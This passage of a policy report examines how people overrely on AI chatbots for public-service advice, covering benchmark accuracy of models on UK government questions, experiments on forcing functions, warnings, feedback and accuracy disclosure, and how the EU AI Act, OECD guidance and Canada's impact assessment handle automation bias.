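The Dutch case cannot show whether high trust lets officials rely on bad systems for longer, because we have no similar country to compare it with, where the law and the model were the same but citizens distrusted the tax authority. Citizens who trust the tax authority may assume that the parents it accuses are guilty, and courts may assume that it has done its work properly. Distrust might have exposed the problem sooner, or it might have led officials to treat more parents as likely cheats.

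Comparing the Dutch and British cases does not solve this because the systems, laws and victims were different. Pickering and colleagues found fairly low trust in the UK government in 2024, but their survey cannot show how much people trusted the courts or the Post Office when the convictions began.

Scandals are also a biased sample of failures, because we hear only about those that someone exposed. Suppose ten high-trust countries and ten low-trust countries each have one serious failure. If journalists, courts and parliaments expose 80% of the failures in high-trust countries and 20% in low-trust ones, the public will know of eight and two. High trust would then seem to make failures four times as common, even though it had no effect on them.

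The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people in high-trust countries are slower to believe the victims. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods and a Danish one for identifying vulnerable children. Both drew wide criticism and stopped operating. These cases show that high-trust countries can reject a public algorithm, but not whether they do so more quickly than other countries. To find out, researchers would need a list of public systems, compiled before anyone knew which had failed, with records of how often each was wrong and how long its mistakes lasted.

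### How often chatbots are wrong about public services

Testing a chatbot on a fixed set of questions avoids part of this problem, because the test also counts mistakes that nobody has complained about. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) did this for UK government services in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. Their team at the Open Data Institute (a British non-profit) and its partners used an AI model to write 22,066 questions and answers from pages on gov.uk, the government's website. The questions cover benefits, tax, childcare and 13 other areas, and are written the way people ask for advice online.

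The researchers tested 11 models on part of this set: 7,355 questions for most of them and 500 for the four ChatGPT models. Another AI model split each response into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combines two measures:

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the response
- recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1
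- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer contains four facts and a chatbot makes eight claims, six of which are supported and together cover all four facts. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.86. A score can therefore look high even when a quarter of the claims have no support in the expected answer.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Declined to answer |
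|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% |

The averages are lower than the medians because most answers were good and a minority were very bad. This is clearest for ChatGPT 5.2, whose average, median and spread are roughly what would be expected if about six in seven answers scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0. A user who tried it on a few questions could easily get only good answers and conclude that it was safe.

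The Open Data Institute gives examples of the bad answers. One model told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. Another said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order, which could have caused a parent needless expense and worry. A third gave the wrong conditions for an allowance for people who look after a child whose parents have died.

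The models almost never declined to answer, so people got little warning when an answer was bad. Asking for shorter answers did not reliably help. When the researchers showed the models three examples of the style they wanted, most of the models that became briefer also became less accurate.

These scores are not error rates, because a claim can be true and still count as unsupported if the expected answer does not mention it. The model that checked the claims was small and was also one of the 11 being tested, and people reviewed only a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs. The models could not search the web during the test, and companies have since released stronger ones. A government chatbot that looks up the current rules could do considerably better.

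Laux and colleagues argue that trust in something is well placed only when it matches how trustworthy that thing is. A chatbot trained on gov.uk is not necessarily as accurate as the site, and a government logo would make the two harder to tell apart.

The damage depends on how well people would have done without the chatbot. If one in seven of the chatbot's answers were wrong, the caseworkers in Los Angeles would still gain a great deal on hard questions. On easy questions, by the earlier formula, they would gain only one or two percentage points, and a slightly worse chatbot would make them less accurate than they would be working alone.

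## Trials of friction, training and disclosure

Researchers have tried to reduce overreliance by slowing people down, warning them, showing them a system's mistakes and telling them how accurate it is. General warnings have done little in most trials. Feedback on actual mistakes has a large effect, but it can also make people more likely to accept the rare mistakes of a good system. The most relevant trial changed what an assistant showed people according to how much they trusted it at that moment.

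A remedy can make people less willing to accept any advice, or it can help them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose Anna answers 70% of questions correctly on her own, and a chatbot answers 90% correctly. When they disagree, she switches to the chatbot's answer 80% of the time. A warning might lower that to 50%. A link to the official rules might instead lead her to check a quarter of the disagreements and treat the rest as before.

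| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Warning | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Link to the rules | 85% | 60% | 89% |

The warning reduces overreliance more than the link does, but it makes Anna less accurate because she also rejects more right answers. Trials therefore need to measure underreliance too.

### Answering before seeing the advice

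A chatbot could ask Anna what she thinks the rule is before giving its answer. This kind of friction is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

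*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier comparisons with encouraging results. Green and Chen (2019) found that people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the AI's advice than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison and found that answering first reduced overreliance. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, although agreeing less is an improvement only when the AI is wrong.

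Spillner and colleagues then ran their own test with 298 people, who imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 real students, participants saw grades and background details and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong prediction for four of the students. Some participants saw its prediction immediately, while others had to make their own first. Half of the participants also saw which details supported the AI's prediction.

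The study's summary reports no evidence that answering first reduces overreliance, but the detailed results show that it significantly increased acceptance of wrong predictions, multiplying the odds by about 1.6. If 40% of people would accept a wrong prediction they saw immediately, about 51% would accept it after answering first. The increase appeared with and without explanations.

Participants who answered first also agreed with the AI slightly more overall, though this result was only borderline. They therefore probably did not reject more of its correct predictions. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. Trying to answer may also have shown them how unsure they were.

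This is one experiment with four wrong AI predictions, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Its measure of overreliance also counts people who had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's prediction. The result is still a good reason not to assume that answering first protects people from overreliance.

Many of the other experiments on right and wrong advice, including the aircraft task, made everyone answer before seeing the advice. Their results may not match what happens when someone like Ben asks a chatbot before forming a view.

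### Questions and explanations

Other designs prompt people to think about the advice itself. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

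The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental effort. Combining them with "what if" questions did not help and may have done harm. Participants still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an agency that chose a design based on users' preferences could pick the less effective one.

Such steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

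*AI Watchdog* reports five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. By that standard, a benefits chatbot should quote the relevant rule so that Anna can compare it with her letter, and not just give a fluent argument for its answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a more detailed display can seem to improve people's judgment when it only makes them more likely to follow the AI's advice. Participants received advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data and was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice based on each kind of data, an explanation, or both.

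People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the simplest display and 66.9% with the fullest, but they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed both kinds more often, which helped because most of the advice was right. Across the whole experiment, they would have done better by following the AI every time. They rejected about 28% of right advice and accepted about 61% of wrong advice.

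### Instructions to stay sceptical

Telling people to be careful takes less work than redesigning a chatbot. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such warnings at Paderborn University in Germany with 131 people in four small experiments. Participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in one session and with advice said to come from an AI in another, at least a day later.

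All participants read that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes, and that they should use its advice. One group also read that human intuition was useful for spotting possible errors, and that its members should be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

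| | Told to be sceptical | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Improvement with AI advice | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The score in the last row measures how well people tell two categories apart, with 0 equivalent to guessing. According to the paper's summary, the sceptical instruction worsened performance, but the results are more consistent with no effect or a very small loss. In a more detailed analysis, the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice. It may also have been harmed slightly less by wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If the instruction did anything, it slightly increased underreliance without clearly reducing overreliance.

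Only one of the four experiments showed the expected benefit. Participants read the instruction once, before judging 216 images, and had nothing to check the advice against. The same instruction might help Anna more, because she can check the advice against a letter.

### Feedback on the system's mistakes

Unlike a warning that a system could be wrong, feedback shows people when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people adjusted to an AI's record only if they learned the right answers. Its results show that this feedback protects people from a bad system but not from a good system's occasional mistakes.

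Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of these with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four discussions gave the AI a good or bad record, and the fifth tested how persuasive it was.

In the third experiment, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, a question the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The table shows how often it persuaded students who held full conversations with it.

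| AI's record in the first four discussions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback more than halved overreliance on the bad assistant, but it greatly increased overreliance on the good one. Each group had between 39 and 61 students, so a gap as large as 67% versus 38% is unlikely to be due to chance. Students with feedback had learned that the good assistant was reliable, but they could not tell from this whether its next answer was right. Similarly, Anna might accept a benefits chatbot's rare mistake because she had learned that it was usually right.

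In the first experiment, learning about the assistant's mistakes seems to have reduced overreliance more than it increased underreliance. All 123 students received feedback, and the final question was one they had been unsure about. By the published figures, students whose assistant had been right half the time until then accepted 71% of its wrong answers to that question and about 87% of its right ones. Students whose assistant had always been right until then accepted 96% of the wrong answers and about 94% of the right ones. Each figure comes from only 16 to 24 students.

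Knowing about mistakes does not always change behaviour. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, students thought that the always-wrong assistant had made more errors than the always-right one. Yet the two assistants persuaded them almost equally often on the final question, in 89% and 90% of cases. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) lists this gap between belief and behaviour among the ways feedback can fail, along with people not changing their beliefs or changing them too little. The paper suggests testing summaries of a system's overall performance when single corrections do not work.

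These experiments lasted one session and used similar questions throughout, so they cannot show whether the gains last or carry over to other tasks. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that research has not established how a system's perceived reliability affects people's checking during practice, and how that checking affects what they can later apply to new cases. The comparison of West Point cadets with the public cannot fill this gap because it did not test training.

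*Verification Learning Theory* proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking them. A task that requires checking, or an assistant that seems fallible, could therefore help by leading people to look at the evidence. The paper also cites older research showing that, unless prompted, people seldom notice that a rule they already know applies to a new case. Anna might learn to check what the chatbot tells her about housing but forget to check what it says about her pension.

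### Disclosing how accurate the system is

An agency can tell people how often its chatbot is right without waiting for them to discover its mistakes. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and participants had to identify the one telling the truth.

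Participants made five guesses and then saw an AI's guess for each transcript. They could submit their own guess or the AI's, and could earn a bonus for being right. The researchers selected real guesses by GPT-4 to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. About half of the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before choosing.

| Adviser's accuracy | Disclosed? | Switched to the AI's guess | Final accuracy | Change from own guesses |
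|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 points |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | +10 points |

The switching figures are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI agreed. Without disclosure, people relied on all three advisers about equally, and the worst one made them less accurate than they were on their own. Disclosure reduced reliance on the two weaker advisers and eliminated this loss of accuracy. It did not significantly reduce reliance on the best adviser, so there was no sign that it caused underreliance on that adviser.

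Participants' expectations explain this pattern well. They expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, so the figure for the best adviser did not surprise them. Disclosure should therefore help most with people who think a system is better than it is. These could include people who assume that an agency they trust would have bought a good one.

The benefit for users of the worst adviser is less certain than the table suggests. Final accuracy was about the same with disclosure (25%) as without it (26%). The uninformed group had started at about 31% and the informed group at about 25%, so bad advice could lower the uninformed group's accuracy more. The drop in switching is better evidence that disclosure worked.

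Like feedback, an accuracy figure can help Anna decide how much to rely on a chatbot in general, but it can't help her identify which of its answers are wrong. A separate figure for each topic would be more useful if the chatbot were good on opening hours and poor on housing supplements.

### Disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a general disclaimer instead of an accuracy figure. In a German experiment on science communication, 508 adults read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

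More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had read about the chatbot's sources, but excluding them did not substantially change the results. The chatbot's answers were correct, so the experiment could test whether a disclaimer changes attitudes but not whether it prevents overreliance.

A companion experiment with 1,059 adults tested the effect of the information's source instead of a disclaimer. For the same text, participants gave a scientist higher ratings than a chatbot for trustworthiness (5.64 versus 5.11 out of 7) and credibility (5.38 versus 4.96). People can therefore be somewhat more sceptical of chatbots than of experts even when a disclaimer makes little difference.

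A warning also did not stop GPT-4.5 from swaying students who discussed questions with it. In the first two experiments, students read that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. When they received no feedback, GPT-4.5 still changed their final answer about nine times in ten. The experiments had no comparison group without the warning, so it may still have helped a little.

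A disclaimer may work better if it stays visible. Peters and Scharlau cite research by Metzger and colleagues in which a notice before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. They also cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance.

### Assistance that adapts to a person's trust

All these remedies are the same for every user, but Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that responds to a user's current level of trust. Of these trials, theirs comes closest to treating trusting users differently.

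The researchers used the same procedure as in their experiment with doctors. People rated their trust in the AI after learning each correct answer, this time from 0 to 10. The researchers also gave science questions to people with at least an undergraduate degree. The AI stated its confidence in each answer.

In both groups, the higher people's trust rating after one problem, the more readily they switched to the AI's answer on the next, whether it was right or wrong. Overreliance was highest when trust was 9 or 10, and underreliance was highest when it was below 5. Everyone received feedback after every problem, so feedback alone did not prevent either mistake.

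The researchers therefore changed the assistant at these extremes. When trust was below 5, it added a supporting explanation, a few sentences on why its answer was right. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Comparison groups saw either no explanations or one with every answer. Each group answering science questions had 30 people, and each group of doctors had 20.

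The table shows the effects at moments of low or high trust, compared with no explanation. The ranges cover the doctors and two versions of the science task, one with an overconfident AI. "Both errors" is the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main error | Underreliance fell by 13–31% | Overreliance fell by 10–23% |
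| Both errors | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Final accuracy | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The timing of explanations mattered. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation with every answer became less accurate overall. On one version of the science task, constant supporting explanations made people with low trust reject more right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations met many misleading ones and stopped believing them. Counter-explanations also helped less when they appeared constantly than when they appeared only when trust was high.

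Both the doctors and the people answering science questions made fewer errors when one assistant combined the two remedies than when it used either alone. An assistant could therefore encourage a doubtful user and slow down a trusting one without the two effects cancelling out.

The counter-explanations did more than make people suspicious. In at least one setting, the combined rate of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones fell by more than the drop in overreliance could explain, so people must also have rejected fewer right answers. This may be because a typical counter-explanation gave the evidence for a diagnosis before mentioning an alternative, so people saw reasons on both sides.

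The explanations may also have revealed some of the answers. GPT-4o, a much more capable system than the simulated assistant, wrote them. It could probably answer most of the school science questions correctly, so its reasons for doubting a wrong answer may have been more convincing than its reasons for doubting a right one. This cannot account for the whole effect, because explanations from the same model helped less when people saw them every time.

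A further test used a real language model, Meta's small Llama 3.1, to produce both the answers and the explanations. Each group had 30 people, and everyone answered science questions.

| | Ordinary assistant | Assistant that adapts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

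This makes it less likely that the earlier results depended on help from a stronger model. But even with the adaptive assistant, people with high trust accepted more than four in ten wrong answers.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays without explanation. On the science questions, making people wait 10 seconds before they could accept an answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing people with low trust a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce their errors. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning, and a public body could hardly justify using it.

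These comparisons are weaker than ordinary randomised ones. The researchers randomly assigned people to an assistant, but the assistant could affect their later trust, so the people who reported low trust in one group may have differed from those who did so in another. People whose trust was often very high or very low also contributed more decisions to the results than people whose trust stayed in the middle.

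An agency would also struggle to copy the method because it requires people to learn the right answer and rate their trust after every question. The researchers tried to estimate trust from information such as the recent accuracy of the AI and of the person. Their best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust people reported, and no method was good at detecting when trust was very high or very low.

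### Institutional trust and the choice of remedy

Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust in one assistant. That trust could change from one problem to the next, but institutional trust usually changes more slowly. Anna may trust the benefits agency just as much right after its chatbot gives her an obviously wrong answer. An assistant that treated her as a trusting user because she trusts the agency would then show her the wrong kind of explanation.

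Measuring institutional trust would also be a poor way to find people who trust a chatbot too much. Suppose its correlation with trust in the chatbot is 0.14, about the size of the link in the UK survey. If an agency picked the fifth of its users with the most institutional trust, only about 26% of them would be in the fifth who trust the chatbot most, compared with 20% if it picked users at random.

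None of these trials appears to have tested whether a remedy works differently for people with high and low institutional trust. A remedy's effect can depend on the person. In the psychiatric trial, it differed for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. People who trust the agency that issues a warning might take the warning more seriously, or they might see it as proof that the agency is careful and check the AI's advice less.

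A trial could settle this by measuring trust in the agency and then assigning the remedy at random, but it would have to be large. Suppose a remedy cuts the acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 30% among the more trusting half of users and from 40% to 30% among the rest. If each person saw one wrong answer, a trial of about 320 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that the remedy works on average, but it would take about 2,900 people to have the same chance of detecting that it works better for the more trusting half.

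## Should safeguards differ where public trust is high?

The EU's AI Act and the OECD's framework for government AI both tie the strength of safeguards to the risk a system poses, and neither ties it to how much the public trusts its government. The evidence so far gives little reason to change that. Whether friction is worthwhile depends mainly on how often a system is wrong and how much harm its mistakes cause, while users' trust mostly affects how much difference the friction makes.

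### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products covered by Annex I, and others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, public services, asylum and criminal justice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

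Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). The companies must also enable these people to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

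In one case, the Act requires an extra check as well as awareness. An organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register.

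These duties would help Anna if an official used AI to decide her claim, but they would do little for her when she asks the chatbot a question at home. Article 14 is about the people who oversee a system, not the public who read its answers, and a chatbot that only explains the rules is probably not high-risk. Another rule, in force since August 2026, does apply to chatbots and requires that people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

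Laux and Ruschemeier find several weaknesses in the Act's treatment of automation bias. Only developers have an explicit duty to make overseers aware of it, but deployers control many of its causes, such as heavy workloads. A developer might also try to meet this duty with only a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should require measures that make the bias less likely.

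The duty is also hard to enforce. If an official accepts one wrong recommendation, nobody can tell whether the official deferred to the system or would have made the same mistake alone. Showing automation bias usually takes evidence from many decisions, and people disagree about the right answer in some of them, such as whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check, for example, whether officials approved recommendations too quickly to have read them.

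### Later deadlines and a weaker training duty

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Commission had wanted the delay to depend on how ready the supporting arrangements were, but the final law sets fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

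European data protection law fills part of the gap, because it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it, even when a person formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still violate this restriction. The court's test fits the problem better than the AI Act's, because it depends on whether people rely on the output, not on whether they know they might.

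The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They now have to "support the development" of it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still advises them in *AI literacy* to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone comes to harm.

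When organisations plan this training, they must consider the people on whom they will use the AI. A benefits agency could therefore teach its staff that claimants who trust the agency may not question a wrong answer. But the duty covers only staff and others who operate AI for the organisation, so it does not entitle Anna to training.

### The OECD framework and Canada's questionnaire

*Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* divides the OECD's non-binding framework for governments into three parts: what governments need to use AI well, such as skills and good data; guardrails, such as rules, transparency and oversight; and engagement with the public and civil servants. The OECD lists overreliance among the operational risks of government AI.

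In its framework, the OECD also advises governments to match guardrails to the risk of each use and to remove those that do more harm than good, because excessive caution can stop governments from using AI that would help people. It also mentions "sludge audits", which look for steps that make people give up or spend needless effort. An agency that adds friction to its chatbot would need one, because a prompt that leads Anna to check her letter might make someone else abandon the question.

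The OECD also recommends keeping services that people can reach without AI. That would help Ben, who relies on the chatbot because the telephone line is closed and would still have no alternative if the chatbot added a warning or delay.

Canada comes closest to a rule that responds to public attitudes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a risk questionnaire that the federal government requires for automated decision systems. The answers determine a system's impact level, based on factors such as its design, the type of decision and the possible effects. One question, in GCcollab's *Text changes to the AIA tool*, is whether the project is in an area of "intense public scrutiny".

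That question is about suspicion, not trust. Judging by its place in the questionnaire, a "yes" appears to raise the risk score. If so, a system that worries the public will score higher than an identical one that doesn't. A public that trusts its government and scrutinises it less could therefore end up with slightly weaker safeguards.

### When friction is worth its cost

Suppose the benefits agency adds a step that asks users to compare the chatbot's answer with the official rule before accepting it. Anna is right 70% of the time on her own and switches to the chatbot's answer in 80% of disagreements. With the extra step, she switches to 50% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones. The formula for final accuracy gives these results:

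| Chatbot's accuracy | Anna's accuracy without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 85.4% |
| 50% | 54% | 63% |

Friction helps a great deal with the bad chatbot but slightly hurts with the good one. Over 1,000 questions with the good chatbot, it keeps Anna from giving up 21 right answers but also from correcting 27 wrong ones. Friction is still worthwhile there if giving up a right answer is more than about 1.3 times as bad for her as missing a correction (27 ÷ 21).

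The same calculation works for any chatbot. Let a be its accuracy, h the person's accuracy alone, d1 the fall in the rate of switching to right answers, and d0 the fall in the rate of switching to wrong ones. Friction is worthwhile when the cost of a harmful switch, divided by the cost of a missed correction, is more than:

a(1 − h)d1 ÷ ((1 − a)h d0)

| Chatbot's accuracy | Friction is worthwhile if a harmful switch costs more than |
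|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 times a missed correction |
| 76% | 0.45 times |
| 90% | 1.3 times |
| 95% | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 14 times |

The figures of 76% and 90% come from tests of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, which answers questions using only the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. With the invented figures for Anna, friction would raise her accuracy by almost three points if the chatbot were 76% accurate, but lower it slightly if the chatbot were 90% accurate. The comparison is rough, because many of the answers counted as inaccurate were incomplete and might not have misled anyone.

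The harm from a mistake depends on the question. If the chatbot gets an office's opening hours wrong, Anna wastes a journey, and she would waste the same journey if she rejected a correct answer and relied on her own mistaken belief. Because the two errors are about equally harmful, friction isn't worthwhile when the chatbot is right 90% of the time. If the chatbot wrongly persuades her not to report her job, she may have to repay months of benefit, whereas if she wrongly believes that she must report something, she may only make an unnecessary phone call. Friction could then be worthwhile even with a chatbot that is right 99% of the time.

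Trust matters less to this choice than it might seem. Ben switches in only 30% of disagreements. If friction cuts his switches by the same proportions as Anna's, he switches to about 19% of wrong answers and 26% of right ones, and the cost ratios in the table stay the same. But friction has a smaller effect on his accuracy. With the bad chatbot, it raises Ben's accuracy by 3.4 points and Anna's by 9.

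Trust can still affect whether friction is worthwhile when friction takes time. If the extra step takes 10 seconds, Anna spends about two minutes on it for each additional right answer with the bad chatbot, and Ben spends about five. Most people would accept either delay to avoid a mistake about their rent, but perhaps not to avoid one about opening hours. Friction might also work differently on trusting people, but this seems to be untested.

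### One standard for everyone

A single standard is the easiest policy to explain and audit, and it treats everyone alike, so nobody has to measure users' trust in government. It also protects people who overrely for reasons other than trust, as Ben does when he has nobody to ask. GOV.UK Chat currently works this way. Its introductory messages encourage all users to double-check answers, and its answers link to the official guidance.

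The same safeguard can work better for some users than for others. A general reminder to check AI advice will do little for someone who sees no reason to check it, and general warnings have had little effect in most trials. A delay long enough to make that person think would waste the time of users who check anyway.

An agency could avoid much of this by setting one standard for results instead of methods. Suppose it decides that users should not give up more than 25 right answers per 1,000 questions. With the chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people like Ben give up 21, so the service meets the standard for them. People like Anna give up 56 without friction and 35 with it. For the service to meet the standard for them too, the agency would have to keep the friction and raise the chatbot's accuracy to about 93%, or find a better form of friction. Trusting users would get the extra protection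 they need without a separate rule.

### Stricter safeguards in high-trust populations

GOV.UK Chat's first trial gives some support to the argument for stricter safeguards. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they associated the GOV.UK name with credibility and a duty of care. This is the most direct sign that trust in a public body can make people less wary of its chatbot's mistakes. However, the finding concerns users' perceptions of the risk. It does not show how many of them followed wrong answers, or whether users who trusted the government less were more careful.

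A trusted agency may also owe people more care. Laux and colleagues point out that citizens often cannot opt out of a public service that uses AI, and that the state wants to use AI but also has to protect people from it. If an agency benefits from Anna's trust because she accepts its answers without calling or appealing, it has a stronger duty to make sure those answers are right.

A highly trusted agency has more trust to lose. If a wrong answer leaves someone in debt, that person may stop believing even the agency's correct letters. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may have damaged trust in a similar way.

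Countries with more trust don't necessarily need more friction. Suppose people who trust the government give up a right answer 50% of the time when a chatbot contradicts it with a wrong one, and everyone else does so 40% of the time. If 60% of people trust the government in one country and 30% in another, the averages are 46% and 43%. If people are right 70% of the time and the chatbot 90%, they give up about 32 right answers per 1,000 questions in the high-trust country and 30 in the low-trust one. If the low-trust country's chatbot were right only 89% of the time, its people would give up about 33, so one percentage point of accuracy would outweigh the 30-point difference in trust.

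A rule based on national trust would also be unstable and possibly unfair. Trust can change within a few years, and the measured level depends on which institution a survey names. People in low-trust countries would get weaker protection, perhaps while using worse AI systems.

A trusted body can better meet its greater duty in other ways. An agency could make its chatbot more accurate, or promise not to reclaim money from people who followed its answers in good faith. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which announced GOV.UK Chat's launch, lists as one safeguard that the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". That may limit what the chatbot covers, but someone who asks whether to report a job will act on the answer even if the agency doesn't call it advice.

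### Adjusting to each user's trust

The main evidence for adjusting safeguards to individuals comes from Srinivasan and Thomason, whose adaptive assistant reduced both overreliance and underreliance. A public chatbot that worked as well would help both Anna and Ben.

But their assistant responded to trust in the assistant itself, which an agency could not reliably infer from a claimant's institutional trust.

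Adjusting safeguards to institutional trust raises serious privacy objections, because the agency would need a record of how much each claimant trusts the state. Trust in government partly follows party loyalty, so the record would also hint at how people vote. Claimants who depend on the agency for their rent might overstate their trust for fear that a low rating would count against them, in which case the agency would learn little from intruding on their privacy.

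Adjusting safeguards to each person's trust in government also treats people unequally for an opinion they are entitled to hold. Two claimants with the same question could get different answers, or wait different lengths of time, because one trusts the government more. If the agency did this without telling them, it would have difficulty defending the practice once they found out.

Critics could also call it paternalistic. Laux and colleagues describe a paternalistic approach to risk, in which experts decide because they think laypeople judge risks badly, and a participatory one, in which laypeople help decide. Making Anna wait is more open to this criticism than only showing her a reason why the answer may be wrong, which leaves her free to accept the answer. The agency could also ask claimants which steps they would accept. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens to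 discuss the future of AI in the EU, and a benefits agency could do the same on a smaller scale.

A less intrusive design would respond to what people do. If someone is about to submit a form without opening the rule behind the chatbot's answer, the form could display the rule. The agency would not need to know whether the person skipped it out of trust, haste or tiredness.

### Adjusting to the system's errors and the stakes

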